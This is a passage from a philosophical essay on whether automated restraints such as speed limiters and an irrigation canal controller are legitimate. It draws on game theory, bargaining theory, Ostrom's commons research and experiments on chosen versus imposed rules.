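But a log can't show whether the driver was right. The Dutch drivers described 262 of their overrides as emergencies, and nobody checked these individually. It's hard to believe that 51 people had so many real emergencies in about three months. To check, someone would have had to question the drivers and judge their excuses, which brings back the official discretion that automatic enforcement was supposed to reduce. Washington State's limit of three overrides a month avoids most of this work, but a driver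 who has used all three may still have an emergency.

A more capable AI could recognise some exceptions for itself. The canal controller could open the sixth farm's valve when a sensor detected smoke, without waiting for the farmer. This would help with fires and other emergencies that the designers had foreseen. It would do little for a farmer who thought the ration was unjust, because the AI would decide which disobedience to allow.

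### Protest and test cases

Civil disobedience usually means openly breaking a law to change it. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, and her arrest led to a boycott of the city's buses. If a machine had kept her out of the seat, she couldn't have refused to leave it. Even Thomas Hobbes, who gave rulers almost unlimited power, thought a subject could resist someone who came to kill them. *Erasing Agonism* (2026) argues that algorithmic governance goes further than Hobbes's theory in suppressing contestation.

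A logged override fits this kind of protest quite well. Ten farmers could press their buttons at noon, tell the newspapers and accept the fine, and the log would prove that they had done it. But if the water agency can disable the buttons remotely, the farmers can protest only with the permission of the agency they are protesting against, and on Pettit's theory the agency dominates them.

A log is also dangerous for people who need to disobey in secret. Those who hid fugitive slaves in the United States told as few people as possible, and could not have used an override that recorded their names. An override with a log therefore protects open protest under a government that punishes protesters mildly, but gives much less protection under one that would kill or imprison them.

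Someone who breaks a law can also give a court the chance to decide whether the law is valid or what it means. A restraint does not always prevent a court from deciding these questions. A farmer could sue over the closed valve without taking any water, but would have to go without the water in the meantime and would need to know who had set the limit.

Restraints can also settle unclear law before it reaches a court. When the French team mapped speed limits, they found roads where signs were missing, hidden or unofficial, and they had to choose a limit arbitrarily for some of them. A driver accused of speeding there could dispute the limit in court, but with a permanent limiter, the engineers' choice would become the limit. An override would let the driver go faster, and the log could help engineers find bad entries in the map, but a court would still have to decide who was right.

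### Whether people need the chance to do wrong

A driver who can't speed deserves no credit for keeping to the limit. Some philosophers think this matters because a moral community needs people who do the right thing for the right reasons, and people can't practise doing so if machines leave them no alternative. Klaus Günther's *Perfect lawmaking and perfect legal compliance* describes the hope that technology could enforce the law in this way, by working out exactly what each person must do in every situation and preventing them from doing anything else.

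Restraints may make people less attentive. About half of the Dutch drivers with the lock said they paid less attention to speed signs, while nearly half of those with the monitor said they paid more. But the British drivers said they became more aware of speed limits with their limiter, so the effect may depend on the design. Both findings come from small groups describing their own behaviour.

Even if limiters weaken people's judgement, it seems wrong to let a pedestrian die so that drivers can practise self-control. Drivers with limiters also still have many other moral choices to make, including whether to tailgate. The objection becomes more serious as restraints accumulate. If the farm's gates, vehicles and bank account all blocked every forbidden act, the farmer might rarely have to think about why any of those acts was wrong.

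An override button restores some of that choice. A farmer may leave the button alone only because the controller logs each use, but people also obey ordinary laws for fear of a fine, and few philosophers think that this makes moral choice impossible. However, the Dutch lock also had a button, and many of its users still stopped watching the signs. To keep people thinking about the rule, it may be better to warn them and restrain only those who repeatedly ignore the warning.

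## When cooperation needs an enforcer and when it does not

A speeding driver can kill someone seconds after ignoring a warning, so there may be no time for anything gentler than a limiter. A farmer who overdraws the canal does harm more slowly, and the nine neighbours have all summer to respond. They may be able to hold one another to their rations without a valve or anyone in charge. If they can, one of the main reasons for imposing the controller no longer applies.

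### The argument from necessity

Put as an argument, this has four steps:

1. It is wrong to restrain people without a justification.
2. The justification for imposing the controller is that the farmers would otherwise fail to cooperate, and all of them would be worse off.
3. If the farmers have a workable voluntary arrangement, they would not fail.
4. So if they have one, imposing the controller is wrong.

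Few people would reject the first step. The second is easier to challenge, because a defender of the controller could offer a different justification, such as the quality of its decisions. But if Estlund and Darwall are right that knowing better doesn't give anyone a right to rule, the defender has to rely mostly on the threat of failed cooperation.

The third step depends on what "workable" means. If it means only that cooperation is possible, the argument would also rule out enforcing laws against theft, because every thief could decide to stop stealing. If it means that cooperation is likely, how likely it must be depends on how much people would lose if it failed. A 60 per cent chance that a voluntary rota survives August might be good enough if the farmers could lose some hay, but not if they could lose their orchards.

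"Workable" could also mean stable, so that no farm gains by leaving the arrangement. A stable arrangement can still be unlikely to start because nobody wants to go first, and one that starts easily can collapse if farms that were generous in June are desperate by August. The most defensible version of the argument requires that the rota have a reasonable chance of starting and that the farms have a reason to continue it. It also compares the rota with a real controller, which may break down too. If the farmers could survive a failed season, they can try the rota before anyone imposes anything.

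Cooperation among the farmers can also harm other people. If the ten farms share the water so efficiently that none reaches the village downstream, the villagers are harmed by an arrangement they never agreed to. Restraining the farmers may then be justified for the villagers' sake. But this would support a limit on how much the ten farms take in total, and the farmers could still divide that amount among themselves.

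Immanuel Kant's political philosophy contains a reply that applies even to farmers who would never cheat. Kant held that however well-meaning people are, their rights are insecure while each person acts on their own view of what is right. Two honest farmers might disagree about whether water that seeps back into the canal counts towards a ration. Neither has standing to impose an answer on the other, and if the stronger one prevails, the weaker one's rights depend on a neighbour's opinion. Kant concluded that people who can't avoid living side by side have a duty to accept a common authority, and that others may force them to.

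This is a serious objection to the third step, because the farmers' rota could work for years without settling their rights. It gives weaker support to the controller, because Kant wanted an authority that could speak for everyone, and a vendor that installs valves on its own initiative is just another party with an opinion. A water court would meet Kant's demand better, and most farmers already live under a state that has courts. They could also name an arbitrator in advance, although a Kantian would ask what binds a farmer who refuses one.

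### The canal over many summers

Some invented payoffs show when the farmers could do without an enforcer. If all ten farms keep to their rations, each earns 10 in a season. A farm that takes extra water gains 3 but lowers every farm's earnings by 1, including its own.

| Farms taking extra | Each of them earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
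| 10 | 3 | – |

A farm earns 2 more by taking extra than by holding back, whatever the others do. In a single season, self-interested farmers would therefore all take extra and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 10 each by all holding back. This is a collective action problem that a valve would solve.

But the farmers will meet again next summer. Suppose they all hold back until somebody cheats, and from then on everyone takes extra for good. Let δ (delta) be the weight a farmer gives to next season's income compared with this season's. It is lower for a farmer who is impatient or likely to sell up. A farm that always holds back earns 10 a season, which is worth 10/(1−δ) in total. A farm that cheats earns 12 once and 3 in every later season, which is worth 12 + 3δ/(1−δ). Holding back is at least as good if

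δ ≥ (12 − 10)/(12 − 3) = 2/9.

So the arrangement holds if each farmer values 100 next year at about 22 or more today, and most people who expect to keep farming are more patient than that.

This assumes that the neighbours always notice cheating. If they notice it only with probability q, a cheat still gains 2 immediately but loses 7 a season later on only if caught. The condition becomes

δ/(1−δ) ≥ 2/(7q).

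If the neighbours catch one cheat in ten, δ has to be at least about 0.74. A farmer with debts to pay this autumn might well have a lower δ. If a gauge on every gate raised the detection rate to nine in ten, the minimum would drop to about 0.24.

The software behind those gauges would tell all ten farmers how much each had taken and leave them to respond, without giving orders or closing valves. A system that only reports cheating may therefore work as well as one that gives orders. If it does, the argument from necessity counts against installing the valves.

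Better detection also permits milder penalties. For a farmer with a δ of 0.9, the threat of one bad season is enough to deter cheating if the gauges catch nine cheats in ten, but it takes the threat of four if the neighbours catch only one in ten.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that nobody knows which season will be the last. If the farmers knew the canal would close after 2030, each would have reason to cheat that year, because nobody could punish them in a later season. Expecting that, they would have no reason to hold back in 2029 either, and so on back to the present.

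Voluntary cooperation also requires the temptation to take extra water to stay modest. In a drought, extra water might save an orchard worth 30 instead of bringing in the usual 3. Even if taking it were certain to be detected, the orchard owner would then hold back only with a δ of at least 0.81. Cooperation is most fragile in the years when the farmers most need it, but a valve would still work then, however impatient they were.

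A false alarm would trigger retaliation as surely as a real offence, so if the gauges gave false alarms in 5 per cent of seasons, cooperation would last 20 seasons on average. When every farm retaliates, each innocent farm also loses 7 per season. The innocent farms would all do better to forgive the cheat, and a farmer who expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating. A penalty that falls only on the cheat, such as losing the use of a shared harvester, avoids this problem.

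The calculation shows that cooperation can last once the farmers expect it. But if each expects the others to take extra, taking extra is the best response, and that pattern can last just as long. Game theory alone doesn't show which pattern a real valley would settle into.

A reporting system also raises the question of legitimacy, because whoever runs the gauges could turn nine farmers against the tenth with one false reading. But the farmers can check a gauge against the water in the ditch, and they decide for themselves what to do about a bad report.

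### Paying people to hold back

The farmers could also pay one another. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, people could settle such conflicts through private deals. In a season when only the sixth farm could draw extra water, it would earn 2 more by doing so, and the other nine would lose 9 between them. If the sixth farm has the right to that water, each of the others could pay it 0.5 to hold back. It would then have 14.5 instead of 12, and they would each have 9.5 instead of 9. If the others have the right to the water, the sixth farm would have to pay them at least 9 to gain 2, so it holds back anyway. The water goes to the same places in both cases, but the sixth farm is 4.5 richer in the first.

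People seldom strike such deals, because finding everyone affected, negotiating and enforcing the terms usually costs more than the deal is worth. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI could change this. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes that everyone have a personal AI agent that negotiates for them based on their preferences. If a child had asthma, their parent's agent could charge diesel lorries for using the street, and a lorry's agent would pay or send it another way. If a neighbour went into labour, all the agents could drop their prices to clear the road. Ten thousand residents near a factory could form a bargaining group almost instantly.

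In Krier's view, governments regulate such matters mainly because bargaining has been too difficult. Central planners know less about people's circumstances than the people themselves do, and communities have long managed shared fisheries and forests under their own rules, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented. If agents make bargaining easy, one common reason for imposing rules from above disappears. This amounts to the argument from necessity with an added prediction about technology.

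Krier limits the proposal. Somebody has to decide who starts with which rights, for example whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier calls this a constitutional choice and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. The starting point affects the outcome, since a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because they need the money now. Some decisions, such as those about the character of a neighbourhood, would go to a vote in which wealth doesn't count. Courts must still enforce contracts, since a haulage company might agree to the charge and then refuse to pay. And the state has to use force to stop a person who wants to release a pathogen, because that person isn't trying to bargain.

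Krier also points out that the state itself can't credibly promise not to exploit its power later, because nobody stands above it to enforce the promise. If the water agency can rewrite every contract on the canal, nothing the farmers pay it will make them secure. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would help deter such abuses. They probably would, but only if somebody has the power to act on what the audits find.

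Economists who have studied AI agents in markets are more cautious about the gains. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce the effort and expense of searching, communicating and contracting, but treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. When applications take no effort to write, employers receive too many to read. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from agents that a platform lends them. A platform's agent may steer users towards the platform's interests. If the vendor of the canal controller lent all ten farmers their negotiators, it could influence every deal in the valley without giving an order.

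### What private information costs

Even if bargaining took little time or money, one obstacle would remain. People often gain by hiding how much they want something, and a faster negotiator can hide it just as well. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no set of bargaining rules can avoid some of the consequences.

Their model has one seller, one buyer and a single object, which could be the right to draw water on a certain day. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and the two values are independent. Either can refuse to take part, and no outsider subsidises them. If the ranges of possible values overlap, no rules can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

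For example, suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6. Under the best possible rules, people trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and the average gain is 9/64, about 84 per cent of that 1/6. Nearly 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

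Under one simple set of rules that does this well, both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. A seller with a value of 0.5 does best to ask for about 0.58, and a buyer with a value of 0.7 does best to offer 0.55, so they fail to trade even though any price between 0.5 and 0.7 would have suited both. An AI agent bargaining loyally for either side would likewise ask for more, or offer less, than its client's true value.

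The theorem therefore limits Krier's proposal without refuting it. Private information is still a serious obstacle in recent research. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) cites the theorem to explain why negotiating parties miss deals that would benefit both. But 84 per cent of the possible gains could be far more than the farmers get now, and the result depends on its assumptions. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) lists research showing that the inefficiency can disappear when the parties already share ownership more evenly, when there are many buyers and sellers, or when a mediator controls what each side learns. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) adds that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough or wealth affects their choices enough. Ten farms that each own a share of the canal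 are closer to some of these exceptions than to the original model.

Schottmüller also found that people can gain more overall by knowing less about their own interests. If the buyer learns only whether the object is worth more than 1/3 to them, and the seller only whether their value is above 2/3, a fixed price of 1/2 achieves 88.9 per cent of the possible gains. A finer version achieves about 97.5 per cent. An AI agent could arrange this by withholding some information from its user, but many users would reasonably object.

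Starting rights matter more than Krier's discussion of wealth suggests. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extended the theorem to Coase's argument, using preferences without wealth effects. In the cases they studied, even the most efficient rules favour the status quo. If the orchards start with the water, they will tend to keep more of it than they would if every worthwhile deal went through.

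Advocates of imposition can also draw an argument from the theorem. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who found rules that achieve every efficient outcome without an outside subsidy. Some people can expect to do worse under those rules than if they stayed out, so someone would have to make them join. In the example above, about 16 per cent of the possible gains are lost because people have the right to refuse, and a ruler who abolished that right could in principle recover them.

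This is a weak reason for imposing the canal controller. To recover the loss, a ruler would need to know how the farmers' values are distributed and design payments that make it worthwhile for farmers to report their values honestly. A controller that sets rations by formula does neither, and it could easily waste more than the bargain would. Even a perfect design would leave some farmers worse off than if they had not taken part, and the others' gains don't obviously justify forcing them to.

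### Holdouts

Deals that need everyone's agreement are even harder to reach. Suppose a company will pay up to 20 to lay a pipe across all ten farms, and each farmer would accept 1. Any farmer can block the pipe, so each has a reason to hold out for more. If all ten demand 3, the price comes to 30 and they lose a deal with a surplus of 10.

Krier suggests that property owners form a club. Each privately enters the lowest amount they would accept, and software turns these amounts into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that exaggerating isn't worthwhile, because it might prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway. That is true of a member whose number doesn't affect the price. But if all ten must agree, the common price must be at least the highest number entered. A farmer who enters 1.5 instead of 1 raises everyone's payment to 1.5, and gains by exaggerating because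 the company will still pay the total of 15.

The club could avoid this by having an outsider fix a price of 1.5 each before anyone enters a number. No farmer would then gain by lying. But if one farmer truly needed 5, the deal would fail even though the ten together needed only 14 and the company would have paid 20.

Krier's other remedy is to make holding out expensive. An owner who valued a property at $10 million to block a building would pay a regular tax on that valuation, and a group that vetoed a project would compensate the people harmed by the veto. These charges might well work, but a farmer who intends to hold out has no reason to join a club that fines holdouts. The proposal would therefore still need an authority with the power and the right to make unwilling people pay for refusing to sell, even if that authority had much less to decide.

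### Promises written in code

People can sometimes bind themselves to cooperate without anyone to enforce the agreement. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which people submit computer programs that act for them and can read one another's code.

On the canal, each farmer could install a program on their own gate that keeps to the ration if the other nine programs are identical to it and takes extra otherwise. If all ten install it, every farm earns 10. A farmer who installs anything else will face nine farms taking extra and can earn at most 3. Nobody gains by switching, so the farmers can cooperate even in a single season, however impatient they are.

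The program is a technological restraint, because a farmer who changes their mind in August can't open the gate. But each farmer chose it, and it restrains them only if it restrains everyone else. No ruler decides the ration or punishes anyone.

The arrangement works only if each gate runs the program the others have read and nobody keeps a hidden pump. Special hardware can prove which code a device is running, but the farmers would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. If the programs test for identical code, one stray blank line would make all ten farms take extra water. A program could instead predict what the others will do, but two programs that try to simulate each other might never reach a decision. And if the vendor can update all ten programs remotely, it has a ruler's power over the farmers.

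The terms may also be unfair. Two powerful farms could insist on a program that lets them take extra while the other eight hold back. The two would earn 11 each and the others 8 each. The eight would still accept, because otherwise they would earn only 3. A voluntary arrangement can therefore be stable and still give some farmers good reason to complain, perhaps to a court with the authority to change it.

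### Threats that leave no second chance

Reports, bargains and promises all rely on people who want something from their neighbours. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a few people who wanted only to destroy had the means to do it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom thinks that if they had needed only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal, many cities would have been destroyed even in an optimistic scenario.

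Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade.

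Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. Among eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000. If all of them tried and the authorities stopped 99.9 per cent, at least eight would succeed. The threat of losing future cooperation would not deter such people.

Bostrom illustrates effective prevention with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. Surveillance wouldn't be enough if governments had strong reasons to strike first, so Bostrom adds a global institution that could compel states as well.

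Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't argue that it is true. He leaves a full assessment of the dangers of these powers to others, but mentions that they could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never let anyone try an alternative. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

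If such a technology did appear, people could no longer use the necessity argument against restraint, because no voluntary arrangement would work. Krier agrees that the state must prevent such threats. But this justifies only as much coercion as prevention requires. Even Bostrom suggests narrower measures against some biological threats, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He also accepts that slower harms don't call for the same treatment. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Overdrawing a canal is much more like pollution than like a home-made bomb.

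Necessity also doesn't settle who should rule. It could justify having someone monitor DNA synthesis, but building the best monitoring system wouldn't give a company the right to run it. Lazar allows for unaccountable power in a rare emergency, which might cover the first weeks after a disaster but would be hard to extend to a permanent system that everyone had years to discuss.

### Traps that everyone wants to escape

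*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) makes a broader case, in which competition leads people to an outcome they all hate, even if nobody wants destruction. Alexander names such situations after Moloch, an ancient god. One example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. A farmer who then disconnects his filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. Others copy him, and a voluntary pact to use filters fails in the same way as soon as one farmer refuses to comply.

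Alexander describes many such traps, including arms races, and doubts that people inside them can get out. He considers authoritarian government, but expects that an authoritarian society would lose to less restrained competitors. He concludes that humanity's best hope is to create a "Gardener", an entity that would optimise for human values and end these contests. This would be rule by a machine or something like it, justified by the claim that nothing weaker could work.

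The fish farms' problem looks easier to solve when the farmers meet every month. If they all reconnected their filters and threatened to disconnect them for good after any cheating, the condition for cooperation would be δ ≥ (999 − 700)/999, or about 0.30. But the threat is hard to believe, because 999 farmers would each give up $700 a month to punish someone who cost them $1. Fining the cheat $300 would remove the incentive to cheat at far lower cost. The farmers would need a way to collect the fine, but a small association with a meter on each filter might be enough.

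Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that real people are not completely selfish, that most of their dealings are repeated, and that they often develop norms against cheating. Competing firms also find ways to stop fighting, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did when they merged in 2000 after working themselves to exhaustion. These examples show that people can escape destructive competition, but not how often they do. Nintil also counts some cartels as successful cooperation, but a cartel can enrich its members at their customers' expense.

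Another of Alexander's examples shows how people can trap one another without a ruler, by enforcing a rule themselves. Every citizen must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must kill anyone who refuses, criticises the rule or fails to enforce it. Everyone hates the rule but obeys for fear of the others. Nintil answers that relatives would admit their doubts over dinner, agree not to kill one another, and spread the idea among their friends. That seems a likely way for such a rule to collapse, but only if the relatives can talk without being overheard. They would have much less chance if they wore Bostrom's surveillance tags, so a system powerful enough to rescue people from bad traps could also keep them in one.

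The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, that Alexander doesn't separate two problems clearly enough. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so each has a reason to want an agreement. But some competitors may only want to consume resources as fast as possible, and may win because they do. No agreement could offer them something they would rather have. Carlsmith thinks that restraining them might require frightening amounts of control.

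Most conflicts on the canal are of the first kind, since all ten farmers prefer 10 to 3. An owner who wanted to drain the valley and leave would be different, because threats about next season would not matter to them. The other nine might be justified in putting a valve on that owner's gate, but this would give them no reason to accept valves on their own gates.

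## Experiments comparing chosen rules with imposed ones

The ten farmers on the canal could keep to their rations without an enforcer if each expected the others to do the same. Game theory can't establish how often real people cooperate in this way, or whether a rule works better when the people it binds have chosen it. Researchers have investigated both questions in field studies and experiments by comparing rules people choose for themselves with rules someone else imposes on them.

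### Irrigators and fishers who made their own rules

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people had managed a shared resource for decades or centuries, largely under their own rules. For example, farmers near Valencia, Spain, have shared the river Turia since the Middle Ages. The farmers on each canal elect the officials who run it, and guards patrol the ditches. The officials meet as a water court every Thursday to hear disputes.

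The inshore fishers of Alanya, Turkey, used to fight over the best spots. After years of trial and error, they made a list of named fishing spots and drew lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The rota needed little policing, because a fisher due at a good spot would be there early and notice an intruder.

Ostrom also described failures. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns with their beach nets but didn't limit the number of nets, and eventually had far more than the fish could support. By comparing such cases, Ostrom arrived at eight "design principles" that the lasting arrangements tended to follow:

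1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in line with what they contribute.
3. Most of the people bound by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the users answer to them, or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
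7. The government respects the users' right to organise themselves.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, people organise in several layers.

The canal controller could help with monitoring and easily apply gradually increasing penalties. But if the water agency imposed it and the farmers couldn't change its formula, the arrangement would violate the third principle and probably the fourth and seventh. None of the principles counts against automatic valves that the farmers themselves control.

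These cases show that people can govern a shared resource without an outside ruler, but they can't show that people keep rules because they chose them. In a study of 48 irrigation communities in South India, Pranab Bardhan found that farmers broke the rules less often when they had written them themselves. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, cite this result but caution that farmers who trust one another may be more likely both to write their own rules and to obey any rules at all.

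### Talk, fines and the choice of an enforcer

*Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, reports laboratory experiments in which groups of eight students decided how much to take from a shared resource that paid everyone less as total use rose. Groups that couldn't talk overused it badly. Talking helped a great deal, especially when it was repeated, even though nobody could enforce a promise. The power to fine one another was much less useful to groups that couldn't talk, because they spent most of what they gained on fines and the fees for imposing them. The most successful groups talked and then chose to adopt a system of fines. However, because groups decided for themselves whether to adopt fines, those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

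In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let participants give other group members their power to punish. Peer punishment alone failed to stop free riding, but groups sustained cooperation when members could transfer the power. Cooperative people who didn't punish anyone gave their power to those who were willing to punish for the group's benefit. The farmers on the canal might likewise agree to install valves because none of them wants to confront a neighbour.

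In an experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon, groups with an elected leader fully funded a project that benefited everyone, mainly because they elected public-spirited leaders and replaced those who fell short. But in some groups, a bare majority used the leader's power to exploit everyone else. In the same way, six farmers could choose a valve and use it to take water from the other four. In a second experiment, participants chose whether to cede authority to an elected leader, and they did so only if they could talk beforehand.

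### A vote that a computer could override

To separate the effect of a rule from the effect of having chosen it, Dal Bó and colleagues divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, the students played a prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen member of their group. Each received 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that student received 10 and the other 60. Cooperation fell from 32 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the tenth.

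The students then voted on whether to introduce a fine that would reduce the payoff for defecting against a cooperative partner from 60 points to 48. With the fine, a student earned more by cooperating if the partner cooperated, but still earned more by defecting if the partner defected. A student who cared only about points would therefore need to be about 94 per cent sure of the partner's cooperation to cooperate.

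For each group, a computer randomly decided whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it randomly decided whether to introduce the fine. The students learned whether their group's votes had counted and whether there would be a fine, but not how the others had voted. They then played ten more rounds.

In the first round after the vote, 72 per cent of students cooperated where their group had chosen the fine and 50 per cent where the computer had imposed it. But groups that chose the fine contained more people who had voted for it, and those people may have been more cooperative anyway, so the researchers compared students who had voted the same way.

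| Cooperation in the first round after the vote | Fine chosen by the group | Fine imposed by the computer | No fine, by the group's choice | No fine, by the computer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who voted for the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Students who voted against it | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |

Among students who voted for the fine and got it, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher when their group had chosen the fine than when it was imposed. Disappointment can't explain the difference, because all of these students got the rule they voted for.

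The imposed fine still raised cooperation among its supporters from 24 to 58 per cent. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the total effect of a chosen fine came from the fine itself, about a quarter from the group having chosen it, and the small remainder from differences between the people in the groups. Someone who wants to impose a controller could fairly answer that most of the benefit doesn't depend on a vote.

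When a group chooses the fine, each student also learns that the others probably supported it, which might make cooperation seem safer. To test this, the researchers ran more sessions with 148 students, in which the computer usually imposed the fine but told each group whether at least two or at most two members had voted for it. Supporters who knew that at least two members had wanted the fine cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time, well below 82 per cent. On these figures, information about the vote accounts for only about a fifth of the gap.

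A vote could also encourage people to cooperate by giving them a shared signal that it is time to start. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the original result with a different statistical method, but found no such effect in an experiment where people's pay for a task didn't depend on anyone else's effort. This is some evidence that voting works mainly by changing what people expect of one another. If so, a vote would probably improve compliance more for a water rota, which depends on the neighbours, than for a rule about something each farmer does alone.

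Students who had voted against the fine cooperated no more at first when they had lost a real vote than when the computer had imposed the fine. In some later rounds they cooperated more under a fine chosen by vote, partly because they met more cooperative partners. Democratic theorists such as Christiano hold that a fair vote gives the losers a reason to comply. These students may have had that reason, but it had no visible effect on how much they cooperated at first.

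Almost half of the students voted against a fine that would have made mutual cooperation worthwhile. Those with higher maths scores were more likely to vote for it. Dal Bó's *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions* reports another experiment in which voting for efficient rules may have depended on how well people understood the game. This is a reason to explain the options to the farmers before they vote. An advocate of the controller could also cite it as evidence that the farmers would choose badly, but it supports that argument no more strongly.

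One limit of the experiment is that when the computer overrode the vote, the fine came from a random draw. Nobody told the students that the computer knew better or had any right to decide. People might react quite differently to a water agency that overruled them and explained why.

### Elected monitors in Uganda

Farmers in Uganda face a version of this problem when they sell their crops. An association that sells in bulk gets a better price, but middlemen come to the farm gate and pay cash, and if too many members sell to them, the joint sale fails. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman published an experiment with these farmers in 2011. Grossman's *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (2011) gives a fuller account of the study, which involved 1,543 members of 50 associations.

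The farmers played in groups of about ten. In each of six rounds, everyone received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and decided in private how many to put in a common fund. The researchers doubled the fund and shared it equally. In a group of ten, each coin a farmer gave produced two coins for the group but only a fifth of a coin for that farmer.

Some groups played all six rounds without punishment. In others, a farmer chosen either by lottery or by secret ballot became the monitor after the second round. The monitor could spend one coin to take three from anyone whose contribution seemed too low, but could see only the amounts, not who had given them. The monitor had no share in the fund and so didn't profit from punishing people.

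Farmers contributed 15 per cent more with a monitor chosen by lottery than with no monitor, and 25 per cent more with an elected monitor than with none. Those with an elected monitor gave about 9 per cent more than those with a lottery-chosen one. This difference appeared in the first round with a monitor, before anyone had seen a punishment. Monitors kept the job until the end, so none could have been trying to win re-election. Grossman concludes that people felt a stronger obligation to a monitor they had helped to choose.

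This would be an effect of perceived legitimacy. It resembles the result at Brown, where the fine itself produced most of the change and choosing it added more. But many people regard a lottery as a fair way to fill a post, and both kinds of monitor were farmers from the group. The study therefore doesn't show how the farmers would have treated a monitor sent by the government or a machine installed by a vendor.

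Later findings about elected enforcers conflict. *Political Accountability and Democratic Institutions* cites two studies from 2020 that found no significant difference in how groups behaved. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which punishment by peers worked better than punishment by a central authority, and other work in which a central authority did better if the group had elected it. Central punishment can also fail when information is poor. In the experiment in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, giving one person all the power to punish stopped people from punishing cooperators but did not increase cooperation.

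How the enforcer earns money seems to matter too. *Punishment*, a review of research on why people punish, describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders' punishments promoted cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee and didn't profit from punishing. The review also cites Ostrom's observation that many small communities let whoever catches an offender keep part of the fine. That gives people a reason to keep watch, but also a reason to find offences. If the vendor of the canal controller earned a share of every fine, the farmers might well stop trusting its readings, even if they had voted to install it.

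### Taxpayers who wanted a say

Participants in the Brown experiment could vote only on a fine. In the tax experiment in *Outcomes or participation?* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023), people could pay to have the recipient of the tax chosen by vote instead of at random, which was the default. The 98 participants, nearly all students at Trento in Italy, each owed 30 units of tax, and nobody checked whether they paid. The possible recipients ranged from the Red Cross and the local hospital to the less popular army and tax authority.

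Participants said how much they would pay under a random default and under three voting rules. They paid an average of 4.3 units under the default and 8.2 when the most popular body took everything. The average rose to 10.9 when the top three shared the money, and to 11.5 when every body received a share in proportion to its support. Even under that rule, only about one in seven participants paid the full 30.

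They would also give up between 4 and 5 units to replace the default with a vote, and the amount differed little between the three voting rules. People offered more if they approved of the bodies they expected to win. Mainly for this reason, Engel and colleagues think people wanted a vote in order to influence where the money went.

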